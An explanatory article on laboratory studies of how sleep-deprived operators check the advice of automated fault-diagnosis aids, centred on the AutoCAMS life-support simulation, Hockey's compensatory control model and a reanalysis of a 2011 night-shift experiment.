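# Sleep-deprivation experiments on operators using automated decision aids

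## What the experiments measure and how they are run

Sleep-deprivation experiments on operators using automated decision aids are laboratory studies of how tired people use a computer's advice. An automated decision aid is software that offers a diagnosis, cue or recommendation, which the operator can check, accept or reject. In a control room, for example, an aid may display the probable cause of a fault and leave the operator to decide whether to order the repair. Such aids are usually right but sometimes wrong, and many of their users work at night. The practical question is whether operators check the computer's diagnosis more or less at five in the morning than at noon.

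Researchers keep volunteers awake overnight, or bring them in before dawn, and give them a task with an automated aid that makes occasional mistakes. They record what each volunteer looked at before acting, and whether the volunteer followed the aid when it was wrong. Total sleep deprivation means staying awake through at least one whole night, and researchers mostly test people after 20 to 25 hours awake.

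### Checking, errors and trust

Verification means checking the aid's advice against independent information before acting on it. An operator who relies on a faulty aid can make a commission error, which is following a wrong recommendation, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than it takes to catch its failures. This definition requires a standard for how much checking is enough, since an operator can miss a failure without having been careless. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used task analysis to set one. For each fault, they listed the readings an operator must see to confirm or refute the diagnosis, then compared the list with the readings each participant had opened.

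Automation bias means using an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. It overlaps with complacency: someone who accepts a diagnosis without looking anything up shows both, but someone who looks everything up, notices that it contradicts the diagnosis and accepts the diagnosis anyway shows only automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of research on both, concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A laboratory task therefore has to include competing manual tasks to produce complacency.

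Operators report their trust in the aid, but researchers have to measure reliance from what operators do with its output. Manzey and his co-workers measured trust by asking "How much did you trust in the assistance system AFIRA?" on a ten-point scale, and they hid the question in an 18-item questionnaire about the whole system so that participants would not guess its purpose. Trust and reliance can diverge. In one of their experiments, trust gradually rose again after an early failure of the aid, but participants who had seen the failure kept checking almost everything.

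Research on simple warning systems distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while the system is silent (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). Research on decision aids commonly uses "reliance" for both.

### Time awake and the body clock

A person's alertness at a given hour depends on sleep pressure and the body clock. Sleep pressure builds with every hour awake and falls during sleep. The body clock raises alertness through the day and into the evening, then brings it to a minimum in the early morning. This minimum, called the circadian low, occurs whether or not the person has slept. Someone who gets up at 8 a.m. and stays up through the night has been awake for 14 hours at 10 p.m., but the clock still offsets much of the sleep pressure. At 5 a.m. they have been awake for 21 hours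 and are near the circadian low. By noon they have been awake for 28 hours, yet they may well feel better than at dawn because the clock is raising alertness again.

A test at 5 a.m. after a night awake mixes the effects of time awake and time of day. Experimenters can reduce the effect of time awake by testing people at that hour without keeping them up all night. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues did this in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, which compared very early morning sessions with late afternoon ones. One of their tasks was a process-control simulation with automated support. People also differ fairly consistently in how badly a lost night of sleep affects them, and comparing the same person by day and by night removes much of that variation.

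### The AutoCAMS simulation

Several of the experiments use AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft life-support system, or its predecessor, the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS). The psychologist G. R. J. Hockey and his co-workers developed CAMS to study how stress affects complex work. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* traces the software to research for the European Space Agency on performance and mental stress in a closed cabin. Manzey's group in Berlin later produced a revised version, AutoCAMS 2.0.

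The simulated cabin has five subsystems: oxygen, nitrogen (which governs cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. In normal running, the software keeps each within a target range without the operator's help. *Pattern Recognition of Momentary Mental Workload Based on Multi-Channel Electrophysiological Data* gives narrow ranges for a related version with four subsystems, in which oxygen has to stay between 19.6 and 20.0 percent and pressure between 990 and 1025 millibars. AutoCAMS 2.0 has nine possible malfunctions, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. They include blocked valves, leaking valves, valves stuck open and defective sensors.

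When a fault occurs, a red master alarm lights up and a counter shows the time since the fault began. The operator then has to find the cause using tank levels, gas flow rates and a history graph for each subsystem. These readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each click shows a reading for only 10 seconds. The log records the time of each click, so researchers can see when the operator checked each piece of evidence.

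Next the operator picks a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator must control the affected subsystem by hand. If the order was correct, the alarm then turns green and the system returns to automatic control. Otherwise the alarm stays red and the operator must continue manual control until a correct repair is complete, so a hasty guess can lose more time than it saves.

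The operator also does two secondary tasks during the main task. Every 60 seconds, the operator must look up the carbon dioxide value and enter it in a field. About twice a minute, at unpredictable times, a "communication link" icon appears, and the operator must click on it as fast as possible. Slow clicks and forgotten entries suggest that the main task is leaving the operator with less attention to spare.

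The decision aid is AFIRA, the Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent. When AFIRA is on, the master alarm comes with a message that names the fault. The simplest version leaves the repair to the operator. A fuller version also lists the actions to take, and the most automated one carries out those actions once the operator has confirmed the diagnosis. In every version, the operator can open all the readings before acting.

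Manzey and colleagues ran the simulation with rested engineering students, and their procedure illustrates how such an experiment is run. In a four-and-a-half-hour first session, the students learned to diagnose and repair every fault by hand, and all of them passed a test on it. On the second day, those assigned an aid practised with it. The aid made no errors during practice, but the experimenters warned the students that it was not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis. Five 40-minute blocks followed, with the aid available in the middle three. Each block contained six faults, which AFIRA diagnosed correctly when it was available. The fourth block also contained a seventh fault, which AFIRA misdiagnosed.

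That event is the first automation failure, when an aid that has been right until then gives a wrong answer. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so a trained operator could be expected to diagnose it without help.

Each participant can experience a first failure of the aid only once, and that failure changes how they behave afterward. In a second experiment, students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings from then on, against 92.0 percent among students who had not. The response to a first failure therefore gives only one yes-or-no observation per participant and cannot be measured in the same person both by day and by night. Measuring how participants check the faults that the aid diagnoses correctly provides more data, because each fault adds an observation and the same person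 can be tested at both times.

### A wrong diagnosis, worked through

Suppose the nitrogen valve is leaking and AFIRA displays "blocked valve". The symptoms below are simplified for illustration and do not come from the simulation's fault list.

| Reading | What a blocked valve would produce | What the leaking valve produces |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin pressure graph | Falling | Falling |
| Nitrogen flow into the cabin | Low | Low |
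| Nitrogen tank level | Steady | Falling |

Either fault reduces the nitrogen reaching the cabin, so the pressure graph and the flow meter both fit the aid's mistaken diagnosis of a blocked valve. To detect the mistake, the operator has to compare the flow with the tank level. Flow is low in both cases, but the tank level stays steady if the valve is blocked and falls if it is leaking, because the gas escapes before it reaches the flow meter. In AutoCAMS, too, operators distinguish similar faults by the relation between readings, as Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) point out in *Misuse of automation*.

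Full verification here means opening both the flow meter and the tank level before sending a repair order. The pressure graph is relevant but not necessary. An operator who opens only the flow meter gets a partial verification score of one out of two. That score arguably overstates the value of the check, because a blocked valve would also cause low flow, so the reading seems to confirm the aid's diagnosis. The operator makes a commission error by sending the order to repair a blocked valve, regardless of how many readings he or she has opened.

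An operator can check every necessary reading and still make a commission error. In the second experiment by Manzey's group, the wrong diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, but the actual flow was much lower. Eleven students followed the aid, and five of them had opened every necessary reading. The experimenters had stopped the simulation at the moment of decision to ask what the students had seen, and three of the five reported that the flow was normal. Manzey and his co-workers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It could be a problem for research on tired operators, because a sleepy person might click through the usual readings out of habit and take in very little, and the click log alone would not show this.

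In AutoCAMS 2.0, the easiest fault diagnoses take two readings to verify, and those of medium difficulty take three or four. The hardest take two readings plus two test interventions in the system to distinguish between two faults that otherwise look alike.

Scores also depend on which readings the researchers count. Bahner and colleagues counted all the relevant readings, and their participants opened 60 percent of them on average. In the first of the 2012 experiments, Manzey's group scored the relevant and the necessary readings separately, and participants opened 93.5 percent of the necessary ones on average. Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring method rather than the participants, so scores are safer to compare within an experiment than across experiments.

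Researchers also report verification time, the interval from the master alarm to the first repair order. When operators are tired, this is harder to interpret than the number of readings, because a longer interval may mean that they are checking more carefully or that they are slow.

### Why these experiments say little about omission errors

An omission error can occur only when something goes wrong and the aid gives no warning. In the AutoCAMS 2.0 procedure above, the master alarm signals every fault, including the one that AFIRA then misdiagnoses, so the operator may be wrong about the cause but is unlikely to be unaware of the fault. Someone who dozed off and ignored the alarm would be making a different mistake, because the system did give a warning. An experiment of this kind would therefore record few or no omission errors even if sleep loss made people much more prone to them.

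Testing for omission errors requires faults that the aid does not report, and researchers have included such faults in studies of rested people. Bahner's group used 14 faults, of which the aid missed two and misdiagnosed one. They counted an omission error if the participant had not acknowledged a missed fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its range. Because a missed fault sets off no alarm to prompt a search, they also counted how many readings per minute participants opened during the two minutes before each fault, when all seemed well. Practice with missed faults made participants open more readings in these periods, but it did not make them check AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly. Watching a system that seems healthy and checking a diagnosis after an alarm are evidently separate habits, so evidence about how sleep loss affects one may not apply to the other.

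A control group without an aid is also useful, because people miss things unaided. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform a simplified flying task with 100 events to respond to, and gave only some of them a monitoring aid. The aid gave no prompt on six events, and any response to one of these, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six and students without it missed 0.18, so most of the misses came from having the aid rather than from the difficulty of the task. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map, and following it counted as a commission error.

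### Measuring fatigue

Researchers also need evidence that their participants were tired. The Psychomotor Vigilance Task (PVT) is a simple reaction-time test on which people respond more slowly after losing sleep. On the Stanford Sleepiness Scale, people rate themselves from 1 (active and wide awake) to 7 (about to fall asleep). The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is similar but has nine steps. Wrist-worn activity monitors record movement, which software uses to estimate when the wearer slept. A mathematical model can then combine that sleep record with the time of day to predict alertness hour by hour.

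## Two opposite predictions, and the earlier experiments without a decision aid

Operators who have lost sleep might check a decision aid's advice less, because checking takes effort and they have little to spare, or they might check it more, because they know they are tired and want to avoid mistakes. Both predictions are reasonable, and Hockey's compensatory control model, the theory behind much of this research, is compatible with either.

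### Why tired operators might check less

Confirming a diagnosis in AutoCAMS takes several readings and some thought. AFIRA's diagnosis is nearly always right, so an operator who accepts it without checking saves this work and, on most faults, loses nothing. In the procedure that Manzey's group used with rested students, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one, so an operator could have skipped 18 checks without learning that skipping was risky.

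Accepting the advice may even be the better policy for someone too tired to check well. Suppose an aid diagnoses 95 of 100 faults correctly. An operator who always accepts its advice makes five errors, while an alert operator who checks every fault and then follows his or her own judgement might make two. If sleep loss raised that figure to ten, checking would produce twice as many errors as accepting every answer. These figures are invented, and a real operator would weigh the aid's answer along with the readings rather than discard it, but relying on the aid still makes more sense as the operator's own diagnosis becomes less reliable.

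### Why tired operators might check more

The opposite prediction starts from the fact that people usually notice when they are tired. An operator who expects to make slips can guard against them by opening every reading and looking at each for longer.

Some evidence suggests that sleepy people use extra time in this way. Sauer (1997), in *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, reviewed earlier sleep-loss studies and noted that people made more errors when the task set the pace than when they set it themselves and could slow down to stay accurate. AutoCAMS gives operators some of this freedom. They can delay the repair order while they look again, although the cabin may drift out of range in the meantime.

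Checking a decision aid's diagnosis is also easier than diagnosing a fault unaided, because the operator has one named fault to confirm instead of nine to choose between. The operator can put the effort saved into confirming it properly. Clicking through the readings may also help a person stay awake during a quiet shift. Some studies of gambling and risk suggest that sleep loss makes people more cautious.

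Operators can know they are impaired under both predictions, which differ only on how they respond. They may defer to the aid because they distrust their own reading of the gauges, or check its answer because they worry about accepting a wrong one too quickly. They cannot tell from a general feeling of sleepiness which worry is justified.

### Hockey's compensatory control model

Hockey set out the model in full in 1997. Research on stress and fatigue commonly finds that people often do their main job about as well as usual under conditions that should make them worse at it. Hockey's explanation is that they compensate, and that compensating has adverse effects outside the main job.

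The model begins with the operator's goals, which differ in importance. In the cabin simulation, for example, keeping oxygen within range matters more than entering a carbon dioxide value on the minute. The operator compares the state of the cabin with the desired state and acts on any difference. When the task is familiar and stress is low, the operator does this almost automatically.

Operators also track how much effort their work takes. 1Cademy's *Compensatory Control Model*, an entry on an online learning site, describes an "effort monitor" that detects when demands exceed what automatic control can handle. A higher, supervisory level of control then takes over, and the operator can respond in two ways.

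A sleep-deprived operator can keep to the same standards by concentrating harder, which causes greater strain. Or the operator can lower the standards, for instance by working more slowly, neglecting a minor task or switching to an easier method. People can also do both, trying harder at the main task while neglecting a lesser one.

Sauer, whose doctoral thesis Hockey supervised, worked from a 1993 version of the model and listed where the costs should appear:

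- **The main task** seldom gets worse, because operators know that a breakdown there would be serious.
- **Secondary tasks and methods** are more likely to suffer. The operator may answer messages late, or control the system in a cruder way that still keeps it within limits.
- **Strain** rises if the operator prevents even these losses by effort. The body releases stress hormones such as adrenaline, which can damage health if the effort goes on for long.
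- **After-effects** may follow a long period of work. A person who has coped well all night may choose the least demanding method on a new task given at the end, so researchers need an extra test to detect this cost.

Effort is also limited. According to 1Cademy's entry, a person under prolonged stress may keep up performance on the main task for a while and then run out of reserves of effort.

For an operator with a decision aid, the main task is to repair the fault and keep the cabin safe. An operator who regards checking AFIRA's diagnosis as optional can accept it unchecked and save the effort for controlling the oxygen by hand during the repair. An operator who regards checking as part of getting the repair right will keep doing it and neglect something else, perhaps the communication link. Hockey's account of compensation therefore fits both an operator who checks less than usual and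 one who checks more.

The model cannot predict which of them a given person will be. Sauer acknowledges this limit, explaining that the individual largely controls where the compensation goes. The model gives only a general ranking, in which the tasks people care about most are the last to suffer.

### What would count against the model

The theory is compatible with both more checking and less checking, so only some other result could show it to be wrong. The clearest would be that, after a sleepless night, operators get worse at the main task but not at the secondary tasks, and report no extra effort. They would then have failed to protect the task that mattered most to them, even though they could have tried harder or neglected the lesser tasks.

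If sleep-deprived operators kept up their performance on the main task and showed no harmful effects elsewhere, that would also count against the model, but less decisively. A defender could always reply that the harm was in something the experimenters had not measured, such as hormones or after-effects. To prevent this, researchers would have to say beforehand which harmful effects they expect and measure all of them.

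The model also implies that, among equally tired people with similar skills, those who try harder should protect their performance better. If those who reported the least extra effort did best, compensation would be a poor explanation for their success.

A breakdown on the main task does not by itself refute Hockey's model, which allows for people who run out of effort or decide to stop exerting it. A large experiment described in Neuroscience News' *The Dire Consequences of Sleep Deprivation* found such a breakdown. In the evening, 234 people did a task that required remembering their place in a procedure, and they repeated it the next morning after either sleeping at home or staying awake in the laboratory. Those who had stayed awake were more likely to fall below a modest standard of accuracy that they had met the night before, and even those who could still do the task made more errors.

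This is evidence against the claim that motivated people can always protect their main task through one sleepless night. But the researchers describe the breakdown as one of "ability (or willingness)". In the model, someone who fails despite trying as hard as possible has reached the limit of compensation, while someone who no longer cares about the standard has lowered the goal. Hockey's group also measured effort, methods and secondary tasks because these two cases can't be told apart from accuracy alone.

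A sharper test with decision aids would set the priority of checking in advance. Experimenters could tell half the participants that confirming each diagnosis is their most important duty, and the rest that it comes second to keeping the cabin in range. If sleep loss then reduced checking equally in both groups, the ranking of goals would not have the effect that Hockey attributes to it.

### One sleepless night and two control panels

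Hockey's group tested the model in an experiment with 16 people and no decision aid. *Effects of Sleep-Deprivation and User-Interface on Complex Performance*, by Hockey, David Wastell and Juergen Sauer (1998), reports that sleep loss did not affect performance on the main task but changed people's methods and worsened performance on some secondary tasks. Sauer's thesis details the procedure and results of what is almost certainly the same experiment, as it has the same design and number of participants.

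The participants were mostly postgraduates in science and engineering, with an average age of 25. They trained for about six hours on an early life-support simulation related to CAMS. Their main task was to keep oxygen, carbon dioxide and cabin pressure within limits. They also had to acknowledge alarms, conserve oxygen, write each fault and its cause in a paper log, and record the gas tank levels every four minutes without a reminder.

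Each person worked four two-hour sessions, two after normal sleep and two after a night awake. In one session of each pair, they used an open control panel that let them view any reading and change any setting at any time. In the other, they used a restricted panel that hid the cabin values and blocked the controls unless a warning was showing. The order of the sessions differed between groups, and at least four days of recovery followed each sleepless night.

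On those nights the participants arrived at 10 p.m. and stayed under supervision, reading, playing games or watching videos. Testing took place between 9 a.m. and noon, so someone who had got up at 8 a.m. the previous day would have been awake for 25 hours when it began, but would have been past the circadian low. They could also drink tea and coffee during the night, which may have reduced the effects of sleep loss.

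Every session contained six ten-minute fault periods. The automatic oxygen control failed in three of them, and in the others either the gas-mixing valve became blocked or the cabin leaked. The simulation had no repair menu, so the operator had to manage each fault by hand. During a leak, for example, the operator had to switch off the air conditioning to stop air escaping, then turn it on for a few seconds at a time to remove carbon dioxide.

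#### The main task

Participants let the cabin values go outside their limits 13.2 percent of the time after a night awake and 12.5 percent of the time after normal sleep, a difference well within chance. The measure could detect difficulty, since harder faults raised it sharply. With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect of sleep loss, but performance clearly did not collapse.

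#### Secondary tasks and strain

Results on the secondary tasks were less regular. The table shows the averages for several of these tasks and the participants' ratings of their own state on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Open panel, normal sleep | Open panel, night awake | Restricted panel, normal sleep | Restricted panel, night awake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faults correctly identified in the log | 71.8% | 58.7% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
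| Log entries that were wrong | 35.0% | 34.4% | 41.9% | 38.4% |
| Tank levels recorded on time | 39.6% | 33.3% | 29.9% | 28.7% |
| Oxygen used | 67.0% | 67.3% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| Effort | 42.6 | 52.8 | 39.7 | 49.1 |
| Fatigue | 36.4 | 61.6 | 31.1 | 59.9 |
| Anxiety | 34.6 | 34.6 | 27.9 | 32.7 |

Sleep loss clearly increased fatigue and effort with both panels. It had no reliable effect on the tank recordings, the oxygen used or the number of wrong log entries. It slowed the response to alarms only with the restricted panel, where tired participants took about twice as long as in any other condition.

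Even that delay is hard to interpret. In later interviews, some participants admitted leaving alarms unanswered on purpose, because the restricted panel gave them full access to the system while an alarm was active. Sauer does not say that tired participants did this more than rested ones. A late response could therefore reflect sleepiness, a deliberate attempt to keep full access to the system, or both.

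The result most relevant to decision aids is that participants with the open panel correctly identified 71.8 percent of faults when rested and 58.7 percent when tired. With six faults in a session, the difference is a little under one fault per person. Rested participants evidently benefited from being able to investigate whenever they liked, and tired participants lost that benefit. Sauer suggests they no longer had the resources to use it.

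#### Looking at the system

Tired participants looked at the cabin values less often. Sauer interprets this as a riskier strategy, in which they waited for alarms instead of searching for problems themselves. This is the experiment's best evidence for the prediction that tired operators rely on automation, but it is fairly weak. The result only just reached statistical significance, and Sauer tested many measures.

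Tired participants looked less but intervened slightly more, making 0.38 control actions a minute against 0.34 after normal sleep. The increase came entirely from switching equipment on and off, which rose from 0.44 to 0.51 actions a minute on a separate count. They did not change the system's settings more often. Switching is easier because the operator only has to react to what has already happened, whereas changing a setting well requires predicting how the cabin will respond.

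They may have chosen to do this to save effort. But Sauer also considers that they knew less about the cabin's state because they looked less often, or that they noticed problems later and had more to correct. If so, some of the extra actions resulted from reduced monitoring and were not a separate strategy.

#### How far the results support the model

The protected main task, the greater effort and the simpler methods all fit Hockey's account. Hockey and his co-authors add that the participants who protected their performance best tended to show the largest increases in effort. The model requires this relation, but participants rated their own effort, and those who had done well may have rated it higher for that reason.

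The published paper and the thesis differ on when sleep loss did harm. According to the paper, it did so only with the restricted panel. In the thesis, sleep-deprived operators looked less with both panels and identified faults less well with the open one. The two analyses may have scored or grouped the measures differently. Until that is clear, the claim that an open panel protects tired operators deserves caution.

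Sauer, Wastell, Hockey and Earle followed this work in 2003 with a laboratory simulation of occasional night work, again using a complex task with several competing demands. Such night work is closer to the situation of many real operators, who have been awake since the morning when they work through the circadian low. Researchers in Berlin, introducing their own experiment with AFIRA, later summarised the 1998 and 2003 studies as showing that sleepy operators may be able to maintain fault diagnosis and management, but that they put in more effort, gather information in less demanding ways and do worse on secondary tasks.

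That summary is only partly accurate for the earlier experiment. Participants did maintain their control of the cabin, which was their main task. However, tired participants with the open panel identified fewer faults, and Sauer counted the fault log as a secondary task. The description of their information gathering is fair, since they looked less often. The decline in secondary tasks was uneven, with tank recordings and oxygen use largely unaffected.

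The distinction between control and diagnosis matters because AFIRA is used for diagnosis. An operator may hold the oxygen level steady by hand without knowing why it is falling. If sleep loss does not impair manual control but makes it harder to identify the cause of a fault, tired operators have more to gain from a good aid, but may also find it harder to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

### Why watching a system differs from checking advice

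The participants in Hockey's experiment watched a system but had no diagnoses from an aid to check. Watching differs from checking in ways that could change the effect of sleep loss, so these results may not mean that tired operators would also check an aid's diagnoses less.

When all seems well, nothing prompts operators to look at the gauges, so they must keep deciding to look again, which sleepy people may easily fail to do. Checking a diagnosis, however, starts when an alarm sounds and AFIRA names a fault, and the operator then has to act. The alarm may rouse a drowsy operator for long enough to do a short check properly, even if the same person would have watched the gauges badly for the previous ten minutes.

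The two also differ in how much an omission matters. Participants in Sauer's experiment looked at the cabin values about 2.3 times a minute when there was no fault, or 46 times in the 20 fault-free minutes of each 40-minute period. If a tired participant looked only 40 times, the six missed looks might make no difference, because the values change slowly and an alarm would signal most problems anyway. But with the misdiagnosed nitrogen leak described earlier, an operator who skips the tank level gets no second alarm and learns of the mistake only when the repair fails.

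For the same reason, operators who look less often are not necessarily complacent. Researchers can list the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, but they can't list the looks needed in 20 quiet minutes, and some of the 46 looks are probably redundant.

The experiment by Bahner's group showed that the two habits can change separately in rested operators. Sleep loss could separate them too, so that a tired operator neglects the gauges between alarms but examines every diagnosis carefully. To test this, experimenters have to give sleep-deprived people an aid and record which readings they open before acting on its advice.

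## A fault-diagnosis aid after more than 20 hours awake

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) tested this with 32 engineering students. Each student ran the AutoCAMS cabin with AFIRA's help once by day and once in the early morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The students checked AFIRA's diagnoses slightly more thoroughly at night than by day. When AFIRA finally gave a wrong diagnosis, seven of the 16 students who received it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

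The researchers call this probably their most surprising result. They allowed for either outcome in the introduction, but in the discussion they treat less checking as the expected one because of earlier findings by Hockey's group.

### The day session and the night session

The students were between 19 and 32 years old, and each received €150. The researchers used a questionnaire to exclude extreme evening types, who might have found 4 a.m. easier than most people do.

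On the first day of training, the students spent four hours learning the simulation and practising eight faults by hand. On the second day, they all passed a 45-minute test. The first experimental session was on the third day, and the second was a week later.

The day session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the night session from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. Half the students began with the day session and half with the night session. The researchers told them all to get up at 8 a.m. beforehand, and an activity monitor recorded whether they did. They had therefore been awake for two to six hours during the day session and for 20 to 24 hours during the night session, which also covered the circadian low. The researchers do not report how the students spent the evening before the night session, or whether they could drink coffee.

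Each session had the same five-block structure as the experiment with rested students, and students had AFIRA's help only in blocks 2, 3 and 4. For half of the students, AFIRA only named the fault. For the rest, once the student had confirmed the diagnosis, it also carried out the repair and controlled the cabin during it.

AFIRA correctly diagnosed all 18 faults in the first session and the next 18 in the second. At the end of block 4, a seventh fault occurred and AFIRA gave the wrong diagnosis. Judging by the timetable, this must have happened at around 7 a.m. in the night sessions, when the students had been awake for about 23 hours.

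Before the first session, the students practised with their version of the aid, and the experimenters gave them the same warning to check its diagnoses.

Reichenbach and her co-authors did not measure trust, so their results are only about reliance. A student who checked more at night may have trusted AFIRA less, or may have trusted it just as much but doubted their own alertness.

### Sleepiness and checking

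| Measure | Day session | Night session |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sleepiness rating (1 to 7) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Average reaction time on the PVT | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Average of the slowest tenth of reactions | 417 ms | 446 ms |
| Verification time | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The students were clearly sleepier at night, and their sleepiness ratings rose as the night session went on. Their reactions on the PVT slowed by only about 5 percent, although the difference was reliable. They took that test once per session, before the first block, so it does not measure how alert they were when the wrong diagnosis appeared about three hours later.

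The students checked only slightly more at night, partly because they already opened almost everything by day. If each of the 18 correct diagnoses took three readings to confirm, or 54 in a session, a student would have skipped about four by day and one or two at night. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

The statistical evidence for longer verification times is somewhat stronger. Students took 3.1 seconds longer at night to send their first repair order. If each fault required three readings, the additional checking amounted to about one extra reading for every seven faults. By day the students spent about seven seconds per reading, so the extra readings would account for only about one of the three seconds. The students may have spent the rest of the time studying each reading for longer, opening readings that the researchers did not count, or taking longer to interpret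 the readings and find the right repair order.

The number of readings is therefore the better evidence of care. If tired students had often clicked through the readings without taking them in, more of them should have accepted the wrong diagnosis at night.

### The wrong diagnosis

Among the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, Reichenbach's group found that the seven who followed it had opened an average of 75.5 percent of the necessary readings and had checked less and less from block to block. The nine who rejected it had opened 94.9 percent and stayed careful throughout. On the misdiagnosed fault itself, the seven opened 61.5 percent of the necessary readings and the nine opened all of them.

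Checking therefore plausibly explains the difference between day and night. Students who left readings unopened were more likely to miss the one that contradicted AFIRA, and few students did so at night. The researchers state that checking remained high at night for all participants. If that includes the one student who followed the wrong diagnosis at night, that student may have looked at the evidence without taking it in, as some rested students did in the later experiments by Manzey's group.

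The numbers are small, though. The researchers tested the difference with an analysis of variance, which is designed for measurements on a continuous scale, and obtained a p-value below 0.02. Fisher's exact test is better suited to small counts of yes-or-no outcomes. It gives a probability of about 0.037 that chance alone would divide eight errors between two groups of 16 at least as unevenly as one to seven, in either direction.

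That figure was calculated for this report from the article's published counts. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, the probability would have been about 0.11. If one fewer had followed it by day, it would have been about 0.08. Either change would have put the result above the conventional limit of 0.05.

Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on similar fault-diagnosis aids, without any sleep loss, in which 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The day group's rate of 44 percent lies between them, so these students were not exceptionally careless. The night group's rate of 6 percent is lower than either, which suggests that the night group was the unusual one. But the wide gap between the two earlier rates means that the rate also depends heavily on other things, such as how people learned to use the aid.

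### Learning to use the aid while sleep-deprived

The wrong diagnosis always came in the second session, so students who received it at night had first used AFIRA by day, when rested. Those who received it by day had first used AFIRA at night, after a long time awake.

The researchers point out that all the students had worked with the system for the same length of time and that none knew a failure was coming. But the students gained that experience under different conditions. Those who encountered the failure by day had practised with the aid, and heard the warning to check it, after a day and most of a night without sleep. The researchers describe the warning only as part of the preparation for the first session. If these students remembered it less well a week later, they might have checked the aid less by day for that reason, rather than because they were rested.

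They may also have relaxed because the task felt easy after their night session. Either way, the seven errors would partly result from having started at night. The practical lesson would then be about how people are introduced to an aid, and the experiment would be weaker evidence of how carefully tired people use one.

The published averages allow a rough check on this. The 16 students who met the failure by day opened about 87 percent of the necessary readings in that session. Since all 32 students averaged 92 percent by day, the other 16, who began with the day session, must have averaged about 97 percent. At night all 32 averaged 97 percent, and since neither group can exceed 100 percent, each must have averaged at least 93 percent.

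| Order of sessions | Readings opened, first session | Readings opened, second session | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day, then night | about 97% | at least 93% | 1 of 16 |
| Night, then day | at least 93% | about 87% | 7 of 16 |

These estimates come from rounded figures and assume that the researchers scored the readings the same way in both analyses. If they are right, students who started at night and returned by day accounted for more than half of the difference between day and night, and perhaps all of it. Students new to the aid checked nearly everything even when rested.

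One interpretation still supports the researchers' conclusion. People may grow less careful as an aid keeps proving right, while sleepiness may make them stay careful. On that view, both groups started out careful, and only the students who were rested in their second session began to skip checks. But the figures fit equally well if learning to use the aid at night made students less careful later.

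The design cannot separate these explanations, because nobody worked both sessions in the same state. Experimenters could add a group that works two daytime sessions a week apart and a group that works two night sessions. If rested people with experience become complacent, the daytime group should follow the wrong diagnosis about as often as the seven in 16 found here. If the trouble comes from learning at night, the daytime group should follow it much less often.

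### What the students did less well at night

The researchers found no overall difference in the accuracy of students' diagnoses between day and night. With AFIRA's help, the students' first repair order was correct for more than 98 percent of faults, compared with 91.9 and 96.1 percent in the two blocks they worked by hand.

Control of the cabin did get worse. While a fault was present, oxygen stayed outside its target range for longer at night than by day. Students also tended to take longer to send the correct repair order, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The main task was only partly protected, so Reichenbach and her co-authors claim "at least partial support" for the idea that operators can protect it by compensating.

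The results for the secondary tasks were mixed, as they had been in Hockey's experiment. By day, students took an average of 1,907 milliseconds to click the "communication link" icon with AFIRA and 2,006 milliseconds without it. At night their responses slowed as the session went on, even in the blocks with the aid. But they entered the carbon dioxide values on time about as often at night as by day.

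The students also rated their effort and overall workload higher at night. The effort ratings rose sharply after block 4, in which the aid had failed in the second session.

Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that the more careful checking explains both the extra effort and the slower responses to the icon. This fits the fact that they counted only responses made while a fault was present, when students would have been checking a diagnosis or managing a repair. However, sleepy people respond slowly anyway, as the PVT had shown before the session began. The researchers do not report whether the students who increased their checking most at night also slowed down most on the icon, which would be a more specific test.

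### More automation and the return to manual work

The two versions of AFIRA differed in degree of automation, meaning how much of the operator's work the aid does. A more automated aid can improve performance while it works, but its users may be less able to take over when it stops.

Students using the more automated version identified faults as quickly at night as by day for as long as the aid was available. Students who received only a diagnosis were slower at night in block 2, the first block with the aid, and then improved. The more automated version also kept oxygen within range better overall, both by day and by night.

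The advantage disappeared in block 5, when all the students had to work by hand again. Students who had used the more automated version had considerably more trouble at night than by day. They took longer to find the correct repair, and oxygen control followed essentially the same pattern. Students who had received only a diagnosis had no more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day.

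Tiredness alone cannot explain this, because both groups worked block 5 at the same hour and after the same time awake. The researchers attribute it to "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity", in which people become less familiar with a system they no longer operate. Both groups had received ready-made diagnoses for two hours, but only users of the more automated version had also stopped controlling the cabin by hand during repairs. Manual control may have kept the others familiar with how oxygen and pressure respond to a fault, which would help them diagnose the next one unaided.

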